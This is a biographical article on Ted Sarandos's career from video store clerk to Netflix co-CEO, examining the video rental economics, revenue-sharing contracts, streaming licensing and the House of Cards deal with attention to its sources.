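# Ted Sarandos: a professional biography, from video store clerk to Netflix co-CEO

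## Work in video shops and home video distribution before 2000

Ted Sarandos (born 1964) is an American media executive who has been co-chief executive of Netflix since July 2020. Reed Hastings and Marc Randolph founded Netflix in 1997 to rent DVDs by post. It now streams films and series, many of which it commissioned, to subscribers in about 190 countries. Sarandos joined in 2000 to acquire its films, after working for most of two decades in home video, the business of renting and selling films on tape or disc.

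### From the counter to the wholesaler

Sarandos grew up in Phoenix, Arizona, in a house with five children. Chapman University's *Ted Sarandos* (2022) summarises a talk he gave to students that year, in which he said his mother bought a video player before the family had anything to play on it. Arizona Video Cassettes West had just opened round the corner. He cycled there often, befriended the owner, Dale Mason, and then went to work for him. Mason had opened a video shop because he thought the two businesses to be in during the 1980s were video and frozen yogurt, and he hated yogurt.

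Sarandos told a US Senate subcommittee that he found behind the counter that he had "a uniquely good memory for these films" (*Written Testimony of Ted Sarandos*, Sarandos, 2026). *Netflix co-CEO Ted Sarandos credits a video store job* (Ma, 2025), which draws on a television interview with him, reports that customers queued for his recommendations. He had planned to be a journalist and edited the student papers at his high school and community college, but decided he did not write well enough. He left college after two years and became the shop's manager in 1983. Mason wanted more time with his family, so Sarandos took over running the business, which grew to eight shops. He told his interviewer it had been "an MBA course and film school all wrapped up into one". Nearly all of this is his own recollection, told many years later.

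In 1988 he moved to East Texas Distributors (ETD), a wholesaler that supplied films to video shops and supermarkets. LittleSis' *Ted Sarandos*, which reproduces an old company biography, gives his title as Western Regional Director of Sales and Operations. *Home Video Pioneer Ron Eisenberg Passes Away* (Gruenwedel, 2014), an obituary of ETD's founder, reports that the firm held 20% of its market in 1994. In it, Sarandos remembered Eisenberg as a mentor. ETD closed in 2001, by which time the big rental chains had their own wholesale channels.

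By 1999 Sarandos was vice president of product and merchandising at Video City, a rental chain based in Torrance, California. He was responsible for what the shops stocked and what they paid for it.

### Why the new film was always out

In Semafor's interview *‘We have to do this really well, all the time’* (2025), Sarandos called the rental trade of those years "managed dissatisfaction". He said shops held so few copies that "almost nobody who walked through the door on Friday night" went home with the film they wanted. Customers hated late fees most, and chains such as Blockbuster, then the largest, were "hopelessly addicted" to the profit from them.

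The shortage came from the price of a tape. *Analyzing the Welfare Impacts of Full-line Forcing Contracts* (Ho, Ho and Mortimer, 2010) reports that a shop usually paid $65 to $70 to buy a rental tape outright. At an assumed rental price of $4, the shop had to rent out each tape seventeen or eighteen times to recover that cost. It also had to choose its number of copies before anyone had rented the film. Demand for a new release peaks early and falls quickly, so a copy bought for the first Friday's customers might never pay for itself. Shops therefore bought fewer copies than the first weekend called for and counted on disappointed customers to rent something else, which made a clerk who could suggest a good second choice valuable. Late returns made the shortage worse by keeping copies off the shelf, but shops had little incentive to prevent them because they also brought in money.

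Economists have since estimated how many rentals shops lost when copies ran out. Ioannou, Mortimer and Mortimer (2008), in *The Effects of Capacity on Sales Under Alternative Vertical Contracts*, used records from 7,478 American video retailers between 1998 and 2002. Shops stock more copies of films they expect to be popular, so a simple comparison would credit the extra copies with rentals that the film would have earned anyway. The economists therefore predicted each shop's stock of a title from what other shops of similar size held. For tapes that shops bought outright, at about $44 after the usual rebates, they estimated that one more copy would have brought the average shop 10.4 to 18.0 extra rentals over the film's life.

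Many customers left without the film. Calling this "managed" seems a little unfair to the shopkeepers, because at $44 a tape those extra rentals only roughly covered the cost of the copy. Sarandos's remark about addiction to late fees warrants more caution, because he was describing a rival that Netflix had helped put out of business.

### Sharing the rental money

Revenue sharing lowers the upfront price of each extra copy. The studio supplies the disc or tape for a small sum, the shop rents it out, a computer system logs every rental, and the shop then pays the studio a percentage of what the copy earned.

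In an invented example, a shop charges customers $4 per rental and can either buy a disc for $20 or pay $5 plus 40% of the disc's rental revenue. After *n* rentals, the shop has made 4*n* − 20 dollars if it bought the disc, or 2.4*n* − 5 dollars if it shares the revenue, since it then keeps $2.40 from each rental.

| Rentals of this copy (invented figures) | Shop's result if it buys | Shop's result if it shares | Studio receives if the shop shares |
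|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −$8.00 | $2.20 | $9.80 |
| 5 | $0.00 | $7.00 | $13.00 |
| 9 | $16.00 | $16.60 | $19.40 |
| 10 | $20.00 | $19.00 | $21.00 |
| 20 | $60.00 | $43.00 | $37.00 |

Sharing is cheaper for up to nine rentals, and buying is cheaper from ten. The top row matters most to the customer on Friday night. If the shop buys an extra copy that rents only three times, it loses $8, so it doesn't stock one. On shared terms the same copy earns the shop $2.20, so the shop stocks it. The studio also gains, because it collects $9.80 on a disc it would not otherwise have sold.

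A shop that can choose between buying tapes outright and sharing rental income will buy the hits and share income on the rest, which is a problem for the studio. Ho and colleagues found that shops tended to choose revenue sharing for films from which they expected little. Under a typical contract, the shop paid about $8 to $10 a tape plus around 55% of the rental income. From February 1999, some studios offered better terms, about $3 a tape and 30 to 40% of the income, to shops that agreed to take every title the studio released, usually for a year. This brought the hits into revenue sharing too.

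Both contracts depended on technology to track rentals, because a studio that earned a percentage of the revenue had to know how often each copy was rented. By 1998, only about half of American video shops had the technology to report this. The industry widely adopted revenue sharing that year, according to Mortimer (2008) in *Vertical contracts in the video rental industry*.

Ioannou and colleagues put the upfront cost of a tape under revenue sharing at about $7 and the total cost, including the studio's percentage, at a little under $30, compared with $44 for a tape bought outright. One more copy of a shared tape added between 0 and 4.9 rentals. Shops had therefore stocked close to the point where another copy would add no rentals, and perhaps past it, because the studios also set minimum quantities. Mortimer, who fitted an economic model to two and a half years of rental records, estimated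 that revenue sharing raised the profits of both studios and shops by 10% on popular titles, with larger effects possible on less popular ones, and that consumers also gained. The 10% estimate depends on her model of how shops choose their contracts being about right, but the stock figures support the same conclusion.

Some in the trade disliked revenue sharing. A column in Home Media Magazine in 2000 called its rise a "sordid history" and traced the practice to Ron Berger, who tried it on his own chain, National Video, and then founded Rentrak, the company that tracked rentals for the studios. Berger sold the idea to chains as a cheap way to stock far more copies than their competitors. Hollywood Entertainment used it against Blockbuster in the late 1990s, and by 2000 more than half of all rental product was supplied through such deals. Small shops without the reporting software had a real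 grievance even if the trade as a whole gained, because they might have six copies of a new film while a competitor had thirty.

### The agreement with Warner

Revenue sharing was well established on tape before Sarandos used it, but his best-known early deal applied it to DVD, a new format. In 1997 Blockbuster's parent company, Viacom, had told investors that it could not yet tell whether consumers would accept DVD. *Revenue Sharing and Vertical Control in the Video Rental Industry* (Dana and Spier, 2001) shows that revenue sharing has an advantage when demand is uncertain and competing shops must choose their stock before they know what will rent.

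In October 1999, Video City announced a revenue-sharing agreement with Warner Home Video, which it called the industry's first for DVD. *Video City Signs Landmark Deal With Warner Home Video* (Widescreen Review, 1999) reproduces the announcement from a press-release service. The agreement covered titles from Warner Bros., New Line, HBO and Turner, and took effect at once, beginning with *The Matrix*. Video City could now offer 800 to 1,200 DVDs for rental "without the costly outlay of capital" that such a selection would normally need. It is unclear whether that range was for each shop or for the whole chain, and the company published neither the price per disc nor the studio's percentage.

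Video City's *Form 10-Q* (1999), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator filed less than three weeks earlier, shows that the company had almost no capital. It had lost $3.8 million in six months. It owed its key suppliers $3.1 million in overdue debts, and on 18 September it could borrow only about $22,000 more on its main credit line. At the invented prices above, 1,000 discs would cost $20,000 to buy and $5,000 under revenue sharing. More of its shops had already moved to revenue sharing on other stock that year. The Warner deal may well have been clever buying, but it was also close to the only way the chain could have filled its shelves with DVDs.

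Video City's announcement quotes Richard Gibson, the company's president, and does not mention Sarandos. Later accounts credit Sarandos with the deal. Among them, the Paley Center's *Ted Sarandos, Chief Content Officer, Netflix* (2009), a speaker's biography, states that he negotiated the industry's first DVD revenue-sharing agreement at Video City and reduced what the chain paid to all the studios. Sarandos spoke about overseeing his first revenue-sharing deals in a 2019 interview for the Television Academy Foundation's *Ted Sarandos*, and he has elsewhere mentioned a similar DVD deal with Sony. Ma places the Video City deal at the distribution business, which looks like a mistake, since the announcement came from Video City.

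None of this contradicts the 1999 text. Companies usually quote their president, and a vice president of product would negotiate terms with studios. The claim is plausible, but it comes from Sarandos himself and from biographies written after he became well known. The word "first" comes from Video City's own publicity. Reed Hastings of Netflix learned of Sarandos through an article about the deal in the trade paper *Variety*.

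### The chain of "almost 500" shops

Video City never had close to 500 shops while Sarandos worked there, although profiles often say that he was an executive of a chain of almost 500, and Semafor calls it "a 500-store rental chain". The company had 95 shops at the end of July 1999, after selling 45 to Blockbuster that week, and 77 at the end of October.

The larger numbers depend on Video City's planned acquisition of West Coast Entertainment, the owner of the West Coast Video chain, agreed on 1 August 1999. According to the Warner announcement, the combined company would have 319 shops of its own and 107 franchises, for a total of 426. The merger was expected to close that December.

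The merger had not closed by the end of December. On 3 March 2000 Video City and West Coast Entertainment signed the *First Amendment to Merger Agreement* (2000), which moved the deadline to 31 August and made the merger conditional on the consent of West Coast's lenders. It also required Video City to try to sell enough West Coast shops to pay those lenders up to $20 million. Under the companies' *Management Agreement* (2000), signed the same day, Video City would run West Coast's shops for a fee in the meantime and keep the two companies' money, computers and books separate.

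Video City filed for bankruptcy protection on 24 August 2000, a week before the new deadline. Arnold (2000), in *Two Recent Bankruptcy Filings Could Have Far-Reaching Impact on Video Retail Landscape*, doubted that a court would let one bankrupt chain buy another troubled one. The merger never closed. According to Video City's *Form 10-Q* (2001), West Coast ended the management agreement in February 2001 because it had sold its last 56 shops to a different buyer. Villa (2001), in *Former West Coast Begins New Era*, reported that the buyer, a division of the Florida firm Video One Liquidators, also took the West Coast name.

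The source of "almost 500" is uncertain, but the figure most likely refers to West Coast alone. An undated company profile, *West Coast Entertainment Corporation*, gives it about 286 shops of its own and 217 franchises, or 503 in all. Later biographies treat the two firms as one, as the Television Academy's *Ted Sarandos* does with "Video City / West Coast Video". But Sarandos left in March 2000, the same month that Video City took over the management of West Coast's shops and moved its head office from California to Philadelphia. If he had any responsibility for the combined chain once it was operating, it lasted a few weeks at most.

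## Buying films for Netflix: discs from 2000, then streaming licences

### How Hastings recruited him

Reed Hastings, by then chief executive of Netflix, read about the Video City deal in the trade press and asked a mutual friend to introduce him to Sarandos. They met in October 1999. Fortune (2024) says Hastings read about the deal in *Variety*, but Hastings himself named *Video Business* when Netflix announced Sarandos's promotion in 2020.

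Sarandos was sceptical. In the same announcement he recalled that the internet was new and that Blockbuster was huge and "had completely disrupted the business model of my previous company". He seems to have had good reason to hesitate. Netflix had launched its subscription service only a month before the meeting, and its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2003) shows that it lost $29.8 million on revenue of $5 million in 1999. He remembers saying yes before the end of 1999, and he started in March 2000.

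Sarandos remembers that Hastings described Netflix "almost exactly as it now works". *What's Next for Netflix?*, an interview for the Directors Guild of America, explains the reasoning that films would move to the internet once the bandwidth to send one cost less than the postage. By mid-2002, postage on a disc was 37 cents each way.

Both recollections were made after the prediction had come true. Widescreen Review's *Personalized Movie-Finding Destination NetFlix Kicks Off Year Three With Top-Notch Executive Hires* (2000), which reproduces the company's announcement of his hiring, covers cinema listings and a DVD price search and does not mention sending films over the internet. But Netflix told investors in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2002), the prospectus for its first public share sale, that it intended to obtain digital rights from the studios when the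 technology became viable. Though "almost exactly" is generous, the idea was part of Netflix's plans well before streaming began.

The hiring announcement also credits Sarandos with negotiating the Video City deal. His new employer issued the announcement, but only eight months after the deal, before he became famous.

Sarandos's first title at Netflix was Vice President of Content Acquisition, although many accounts make him chief content officer from the start, including Carsey-Wolf Center (2012), the Los Angeles Times' *Ted Sarandos upends Hollywood with Netflix revolution* (2013) and the summary of his own interview for the Television Academy Foundation. He signed contracts under that title, and the May 2002 prospectus still used it, listing him as a "key employee" rather than an executive officer. Netflix's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2004) shows that two other vice presidents had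 become "chief" officers by March 2004, but it does not give his title because it covers only directors and executive officers, and he was neither. He became chief content officer at some point between May 2002 and spring 2007, when Greenberg (2007) interviewed him under that title for *Straight to DVD*.

### The Columbia TriStar contract

His first task was to repeat the Video City arrangement on a larger scale. FindLaw's *Agreement* (2000) reproduces Netflix's contract with Columbia TriStar Home Entertainment, which released Sony's films on disc. Netflix blacked out the percentages, the upfront price and most other numbers before filing the contract with the US securities regulator.

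The contract ran for five years from 1 June 2000 and covered only the United States. Netflix took the studio's new DVD releases "on an output basis", a trade term for taking all of a studio's releases instead of picking titles. Studios had been offering video shops better terms in return for a similar commitment since early 1999. The rule for how many copies Netflix had to order changed after the first two years.

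Netflix paid Columbia TriStar an upfront amount for each disc plus a percentage of the revenue from renting it. A rental counted "each and every time" Netflix mailed the disc to a customer, whether or not the customer watched it. Netflix could set its own prices. It had to give the studio a place in the website's "New Release" section and a Columbia TriStar page that customers could reach directly from the home page.

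Many of the remaining terms dealt with verifying the rental count. Every week Netflix reported each day's rentals, and the studio chose the report's format if the two sides disagreed. Netflix paid a fee for any disc that went missing during the sharing period. Once a year the studio could have an independent auditor check Netflix's books. The studio paid for the audit unless the errors came to 5% or more of what Netflix owed, in which case Netflix paid. The studio could also spot-check a warehouse on 48 hours' notice.

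The contract is dated 1 May 2000, but Sarandos signed it on 4 March 2002. It also uses the name Netflix, Inc., which the company adopted only that month. The two companies had announced their deal in December 2000, so they were probably finalising an existing arrangement before the share sale.

### Sharing a flat monthly fee

A video shop charges for each rental, so a studio's percentage is easy to calculate. Netflix subscribers paid $19.95 a month for unlimited rentals by post, with up to three discs at a time, so individual rentals had no price. The Columbia TriStar contract addressed this in a schedule of three scenarios, all of which are redacted.

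According to its annual report, Netflix shared a percentage of its subscription revenue and recorded the expense each time it mailed a disc. The simplest method consistent with this outline would be to divide the monthly fee by the number of discs mailed and treat the result as the price of each rental.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a subscriber pays $20 and the studios' share is 40%. If she receives five discs, each rental counts as $4 and earns its studio $1.60. If she receives ten, each counts as $2 and earns 80 cents. Either way the studios collect $8 in all, assuming that every disc is on shared terms. (Five is about right. In April 2002 Netflix handled 5.8 million discs, counting both directions, for a little over 600,000 subscribers.)

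The heavy renter still costs Netflix more, because Netflix pays postage both ways on every disc. Some contracts also set a minimum payment per mailing. With a $1 minimum, the studios would collect $10 for the subscriber who rented ten discs. Such minimums may be why Netflix warned investors that faster exchanges had raised its revenue-sharing costs as well as its shipping costs.

Older films were usually cheaper to supply, because Netflix generally shared revenue on a title for only 12 months. According to Netflix's prospectus, about 70% of its rental activity came from older titles, whereas a national rental chain earned nearly 70% of its rental revenue from new releases. Netflix's recommendation software therefore saved money when it led subscribers to older films they liked. Video shops had benefited for much the same reason when a good clerk suggested an alternative to a customer's first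 choice.

### Warner's terms, and a share of the company

The Warner contract of June 2000, FindLaw's *Revenue Sharing Output License Terms (Retailer)* (2000), had the same basic structure. Netflix made an initial payment for each film and then shared revenue with Warner, again for five years. Warner kept legal ownership of the discs, and Netflix could not use them as collateral. Netflix had to send Warner monthly statements and display its films at least as prominently as any other studio's.

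Warner also received 1.204% of Netflix's shares. Netflix had to top up the holding if that percentage fell before the company went public, and it could not give another studio a larger stake for a similar deal. Columbia TriStar and DreamWorks received the same percentage in 2000, and Fox and Universal followed in 2001. The five holdings became 1,596,415 ordinary shares when Netflix went public in May 2002, worth about $24 million at the offer price of $15. The studios charged little cash for the discs and took part of the price in shares. Sarandos signed both contracts, though it is unclear who at Netflix proposed paying this way.

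Sound & Vision's *NetFlix Signs Revenue-sharing Pacts with Warner, Columbia* reported the announcement of both deals on 7 December 2000. Warren Lieberfarb, president of Warner Home Video, called Netflix "our fastest growing customer for DVD rentals".

### What the contracts changed

Before these agreements, Netflix bought fewer copies of each film and used them for longer. By early 2003 it had revenue-sharing agreements with more than 50 studios and distributors, and acquired roughly 60% to 80% of its discs through them each quarter. It stocked 14,500 titles on 5.1 million discs. Subscribers rose from 292,000 at the end of 2000 to 857,000 at the end of 2002. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of discs and postage, rose from about 31% to 49%.

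The annual report does not support crediting the contracts with all of this. It gives the change in each type of cost, from which one can calculate where each dollar of subscription revenue went.

| Cost per dollar of subscription revenue | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue-sharing payments | 4¢ | 20¢ |
| Writing down the cost of discs | 32¢ | 10¢ |
| Shares issued to studios | 1¢ | 2¢ |
| Postage and packaging | 32¢ | 19¢ |
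| Total | 69¢ | 51¢ |

The cost of the films fell by 5 cents, from 37 to 32, while postage and packaging fell by 13 cents. Netflix had improved its packaging, raised the price by $4 for some subscribers and cut the number of discs a subscriber could hold from four to three. A change in accounting also moved some of the cost of older discs into 2001, which makes 2002 look better than it otherwise would.

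Subscriber growth had other causes too. The number of American households with a DVD player rose from 25 million to 37 million during 2002, and Netflix went from one shipping centre to 13. In the first half of 2001, Netflix was receiving many discs through revenue sharing, but its subscribers only increased from 292,000 to 308,000 because it had cut back its free trials. They rose from 334,000 to 456,000 in the last quarter of the year, when Netflix offered more trials and spent more on paid referrals. Revenue sharing helped Netflix serve new subscribers, but it doesn't seem to have been what attracted them.

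The clearest benefit was the cash saved. Netflix spent 63% less on acquiring discs in 2001 than in 2000, while its subscribers increased by more than half. Sarandos had again found a way to stock films for a company short of money. Netflix had lost $57.4 million in 2000, abandoned a planned share sale and ended the year with $14.9 million in the bank.

Even with the contracts, Netflix still had to guess demand, because it ordered before a film's release and could rarely get more copies under the contracts later. But subscribers kept a queue of films they wanted, so when one was unavailable, Netflix mailed the next one it had, whereas a video store customer might have left with nothing.

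### Why the discs were no use for streaming

When Netflix began streaming in 2007, its large stock of discs did not give it the right to stream the films on them. The Warner contract licensed films "in the DVD format only for rental only", and Columbia TriStar's was limited to rental by mail. Netflix had simply bought its Paramount and MGM discs. American copyright law allows the owner of a disc to rent it out without the studio's permission, but streaming a film to the public requires a licence.

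The studios had already promised many of those rights elsewhere. They released films in windows, periods when one outlet had a film before the next could show it. In 2002 home video came about six months after cinemas, pay-per-view at seven to nine months, satellite and cable at a year, and basic cable and syndicated television (repeats sold to local stations) after two or three years. This order had suited Netflix as a DVD business because discs were the first release after cinemas. Streaming services had no established place in it, and a studio that licensed a film to one risked upsetting outlets that paid far more.

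The streaming catalogue was therefore thin. A company biography from about 2008, reproduced by LittleSis, lists 90,000 titles on DVD and just over 7,000 films and television episodes to stream. The streaming figure counts each episode separately, so the real gap in titles was wider. Sarandos told Semafor that customers called the selection "horrible".

Sarandos licensed titles that the usual release windows had left available, including series that had been cancelled or had too few episodes for syndication, and titles that were too foreign or too risqué for broadcasters. He named *Arrested Development*, a cancelled American comedy, and the foreign-language films *La Vie en Rose* and *Pan's Labyrinth* as early successes. This was a sensible way to buy from a weak position, because a licence costs less when nobody else is bidding. By March 2009, according to the Paley Center's *Roundtable Breakfast*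 (2009), he ran an office of 75 people in Beverly Hills. Netflix had 31 general and administrative staff in total at the end of 2002.

Series still on the air were more valuable to Netflix. In his interview for the Television Academy Foundation, Sarandos described licensing the first two seasons of *Breaking Bad*, a crime drama, while the cable channel AMC was showing the third. Viewers could catch up on Netflix and then watch new episodes on AMC, and he said the total audience grew. The prospect of a larger audience gave channels a reason to license series to Netflix, though a well-liked drama might have gained viewers anyway.

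### Letting go of the DVD

At first, Netflix wanted to protect its disc business. Sarandos told Semafor that the instruction was "Don't do anything to screw up the DVD business", because discs made all the profit. When Greenberg asked in 2007 whether downloads would replace DVD rental, Sarandos praised the disc as cheap, portable and playable in nearly every home with a television.

Sarandos said the change of mind took about 18 months and came once subscribers were watching more hours online than on disc. That seems too quick if he was counting from the launch of streaming, because it would put the change in mid-2008, when the streaming catalogue was still small. Netflix did not try to separate its disc and streaming businesses until 2011.

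That year Netflix announced that a new company, Qwikster, would take over the discs. Subscribers who wanted both discs and streaming would have needed two accounts on two websites, and a recent price rise had already angered many of them. Customers and investors revolted, and Netflix dropped the plan within weeks. Semafor blames the revolt on a badly handled announcement, but the plan itself also made using both services less convenient.

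Netflix then let the disc business shrink, and its leaders began to hold company meetings without the DVD staff. Sarandos told Semafor that they had not meant to be "rough", but argued that a company protecting a doomed source of profit at the expense of growth is "toast". He had made the same criticism of Blockbuster and its late fees. Netflix gave up discs more slowly than his summary suggests, and rented them by post until 2023.

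## The move into original programming

### Red Envelope Entertainment

Netflix first financed films while it still depended on discs. In 2006 it set up Red Envelope Entertainment, named after its DVD mailing envelopes, to buy or help pay for independent films. According to the Paley Center, Sarandos led the unit. In his interview for the Television Academy Foundation, he described *The Comedians of Comedy*, a documentary about stand-up comics, as the company's first attempt at original programming. The comedian Louis C.K. was going to take part but could not because he had just signed with the cable channel HBO.

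The unit aimed to acquire about 75 titles a year and put around a dozen of them in cinemas, according to The New York Sun's *Netflix Spreads Its Wings Across the Film World*. Netflix bought the rights to a film at a festival, often with a partner, and resold some of them to recover part of the cost. A short cinema run got the film reviewed, and Netflix then recommended the disc to subscribers who had liked similar films. Its rental records gave it some reason to think this would work. *Hotel Rwanda* had made a modest $23 million in cinemas but had outperformed *The Da Vinci Code* on Netflix.

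Red Envelope's titles included *Sherrybaby*, a drama with Maggie Gyllenhaal, and *No End in Sight*, an Oscar-nominated documentary about the Iraq war. Netflix closed the unit in July 2008, cutting four jobs. Blake (2008), in *Another Indie Label Bites the Dust*, reproduces a news report in which a spokesman said that financing films was not the company's forte, and that Netflix staff kept meeting their studio partners at festivals and "we didn't want to compete" with them. Blake, a film-maker, thought the real reason was that the films lost money. Both explanations may be true, since a very profitable unit might have been worth some friction with the studios. Netflix also needed those studios to license films for its new streaming service.

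### HBO's refusal and *Lilyhammer*

As Netflix grew, Sarandos began to expect that rivals would stop selling it shows. He told Semafor that he tested this by offering HBO "an enormous amount of money" for *Deadwood*, a western with language "so filthy" that no broadcaster would buy it. HBO had no other likely buyer, so if it turned down a high price, it probably wouldn't sell to Netflix at all. HBO refused, and Sarandos concluded, "We'd better get good at this ourselves."

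He told this story in 2025 without giving the date or the sum, but his earlier statements support the general point. In March 2011 he wrote that Netflix had added serial dramas from many channels, "with the notable exception of HBO" (Gruenwedel, 2011, *Netflix Officially Grabs 'Cards'*). In June 2012 he told the Carsey-Wolf Center, a media research centre in California, that it would be "much easier" if HBO, Showtime and Starz sold him their past seasons.

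HBO refused to sell its series to Sarandos, but some other suppliers were willing. The series he listed in 2011 included *Dexter* and *Weeds*, both made for Showtime, and AMC was still selling to him in 2012. But Netflix subscribers especially liked long serial dramas, which most networks avoided because they were expensive and hard to make money from. The premium channels that did make them were competing with Netflix for subscribers.

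Netflix got its first original series partly by luck. Steven Van Zandt, an actor and a guitarist in Bruce Springsteen's band, called Sarandos about *Lilyhammer*, a Norwegian series in which Van Zandt played a New York gangster hiding in Lillehammer. Norway's public broadcaster showed it first, so it was a Netflix original only in that Netflix had the exclusive first showing in the United States.

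Netflix released the whole first season at once in February 2012, after Sarandos persuaded Van Zandt to accept the idea. Sarandos told Semafor that there was no grand strategy and he had been thinking, "I'm not sure what to do here." Les Moonves, then head of CBS, called Sarandos to ask whether he knew how television worked.

### The terms of *House of Cards*

By then Netflix had agreed to a much larger deal. In March 2011 it announced *House of Cards*, an American remake of a BBC series about a ruthless politician. David Fincher, the director of *The Social Network*, was executive producer, and Kevin Spacey was the star. Next TV's *Netflix Acquires Streaming Rights to 'House of Cards' TV Series* reported that Netflix had outbid channels including HBO and AMC for the series.

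In a blog post quoted in the Inquirer's *Netflix series to star Kevin Spacey* (2011), Sarandos wrote that Netflix was agreeing to license the show in advance, but "we aren't producing the show and don't own it." Netflix had usually waited until a season had run elsewhere before licensing it. The studio, Media Rights Capital, kept ownership. Netflix's exclusive rights covered the United States and Canada, which presumably left the studio free to sell the series in other countries.

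Netflix guaranteed two seasons, or 26 episodes, which gave the makers secure work and let them plan a long story without worrying about cancellation after the first few episodes. But it also meant Netflix had to pay for a second season even if few people watched the first. Sarandos told the Carsey-Wolf Center that the guarantee won Fincher over, and that other buyers "all thought we were nuts".

Sarandos did without a pilot, the trial episode that networks paid for before deciding whether to order a series. He estimated that a pilot for the show would cost $8 million to $14 million. A network that rejected the pilot would lose only that money, whereas 26 episodes at $4 million each would cost $104 million. Sarandos argued that a rejected pilot leaves a network with nothing to show, while he would have 26 hours of drama that was "at worst" mediocre.

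This argument works better for Netflix than for a network, because a mediocre series in a streaming catalogue doesn't take an evening slot from something better. It still seems optimistic, because a series can be worse than mediocre, and $104 million is a lot to pay for a mediocre one.

Producers also took on some of the risk. Sarandos wanted them to arrive with scripts, a cast and a "bible", the document that sets out a series' characters and plot. A network would normally have paid for much of this work. Producers who paid for it themselves could lose their money if Netflix declined the series.

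Sarandos also promised Fincher creative freedom. A network can use a pilot to demand changes before it orders more episodes. Netflix had given up that leverage, so it would have had few ways to correct the series if Fincher had gone wrong.

The release plan came after the deal was announced. That day, The Christian Science Monitor's *Netflix announces first exclusive TV series deal* reported only that episodes might come out in bunches. Sarandos said viewers did not have to discover the show in its first week, or even its first year. Netflix released all 13 episodes of the first season on 1 February 2013. He later called releasing them together "a super-practical decision", because subscribers watching older series rarely stopped after one episode.

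The writers no longer had to bring viewers back each week, and Netflix could not drop the series halfway through a season because of poor early ratings. But Netflix had to pay for the whole season before it knew how viewers would respond. A subscriber could also watch everything within a month and then cancel.

### What Netflix paid

The $100 million figure usually given for the deal began as an estimate. Two days before the announcement, TVWeek (2011) quoted the trade site Deadline, which estimated that an expensive drama cost $4 million to $6 million an episode and a big launch cost tens of millions more, so it believed the deal was worth more than $100 million. This was a guess at the cost of making and launching the series, which might differ from what Netflix would pay. Fortune's *Netflix buys its first original show starring Kevin Spacey* (2011) called $100 million "the number being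 thrown around".

Netflix did not disclose the price but hinted that it was far lower than $100 million, according to VideoNuze's *Netflix Lays Down Its Bets on "House of Cards"*. Sarandos said Media Rights Capital was "deficit financing" the series, meaning that the studio was covering part of the production cost itself and hoped to recover it from other sales. Netflix had a motive to reassure its investors, so it may have understated the price. The Los Angeles Times later stated as fact that Netflix had committed $100 million, in a passage quoted in the Canada Media Fund's *Data-driven development*.

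Netflix could afford even the full $100 million, which came to $5 for each of its roughly 20 million subscribers. At $8 a month, Netflix would have recovered the money if the series had attracted or kept about a million subscribers for one year, leaving aside its other costs. Sarandos called the series "a manageable risk" in his blog post, which seems fair.

### Payment in advance

For its later originals, especially those it owned outright, Netflix typically paid makers a large sum upfront instead of back-end payments, which makers receive later if a work earns well. Traditionally, that money came from selling repeats and foreign rights, but Netflix kept its originals for its own subscribers, so it had little income from such sales to share.

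Suppose, with invented figures, that a creator can choose between an extra $2 million in advance and a back-end payment of $9 million if the series is a hit. The advance is worth more on average unless the chance of a hit is above 2/9 (about 22%). Most series fail, so most creators would do better with the advance. But a creator who takes the advance and then has a hit ends up $7 million worse off, and those are the creators who complain. Hwang Dong-hyuk, who created the Korean series *Squid Game*, one of Netflix's biggest hits, said the company had paid him what his contract specified and no bonus.

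Sarandos has defended paying creators in advance by comparing Netflix with YouTube, where he told Semafor they could develop their ideas but would get no upfront funding. This is a reasonable answer for a newcomer with no money. Producers with a record of hits have more to lose from a fixed fee, but they can also demand a bigger one. Netflix signed large deals with several of them, including Shonda Rhimes and Ryan Murphy.

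Netflix paid the maker of an original a fixed price, and for years it published no regular viewing figures to show what a hit was worth. This was nearly the opposite of the revenue-sharing contracts that had built Sarandos's reputation, under which studios could check the rental count.

### Did data choose the show?

Netflix encouraged the idea that it had chosen *House of Cards* based on data. On the day of the deal, its spokesman told VideoNuze that the company had analyzed how much subscribers watched political thrillers, serial dramas, the British original, and other work by Fincher and Spacey.

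David Carr of the New York Times gave the best-known version of this account in February 2013. *Netflix's Transformation* (Giesler, 2014) quotes Carr as writing that Netflix "ran the numbers" and found that the audiences for Fincher's films, Spacey's films and the British series overlapped. The Los Angeles Times reported that Sarandos studied similar figures before he made Fincher an offer, but it also credited Beau Willimon's script and Fincher's track record.

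An overlap like this can help estimate how many people might try a series, but not whether the script is good. HBO and AMC reportedly wanted the series too, even though they did not have Netflix's data. A new Fincher drama starring Spacey was attractive without it. More plausibly, the data gave Sarandos the confidence to promise two seasons.

His own comments before the launch support this. He told the Carsey-Wolf Center that Netflix used data mainly to decide how much to pay for a programme, rather than whether to have it. He was talking about licensed programmes, but Netflix had licensed *House of Cards* too. In the same interview, he explained that he had backed it because of the stars, the scripts and the producers' track records, but did not mention viewing data.

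Data had a clearer role in promotion. Netflix first used a new series's attributes to guess which subscribers would like it, then replaced those guesses with the ratings of the first couple of hundred viewers. It displayed *House of Cards* more prominently to subscribers who seemed likely to enjoy it.

Tim Wu's 2015 article in The New Yorker gave human judgement more weight. Sarandos told him that the mix was 70% data and 30% judgement, but that the 30% needed to be on top. Judgement had the final say, so the percentages alone understate its role. *Industry Lore and Algorithmic Programming on Netflix*, a column from the same year, objected that press accounts overlooked the people who interpreted the data.

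Three years later Sarandos reversed the numbers. SlashFilm's *Netflix Reveals More About How Its Data Works* quotes him describing the mix as "70 percent gut and 30 percent data". His example was *The End of the F\*\*\*ing World*, a dark comedy that became a hit although Netflix had expected it to disappoint.

Neither ratio is a measurement, and the change may partly reflect public relations. Karin van Es, a media scholar, compares the two in *Netflix & Big Data* (2023) and links them to Netflix's effort to present itself as an entertainment company instead of a technology company. But if judgement also came first in 2015, Sarandos's view of how decisions were made may have changed less than the percentages he gave.

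### Who else made the decisions

Sarandos told the Television Academy Foundation that almost every executive on his team could approve a programme. Cindy Holland, the vice president of original content, used models that projected the audience for an idea and led discussions about renewing series. *Inside The Binge Factory* (Adalian, 2018) describes her running one of these meetings.

Lisa Nishimura joined Netflix in 2007 to acquire independent films and reported to Sarandos. In 2013 she started the company's original documentary and stand-up comedy programmes, and her productions included *Making a Murderer* and *13th*. Reed Hastings, as chief executive, had built the subscription business that paid for the original programming. Profiles that credit Sarandos with the whole catalogue also leave out the studios and producers who brought him finished proposals, as Media Rights Capital did with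 *House of Cards*.

### Awards and spending

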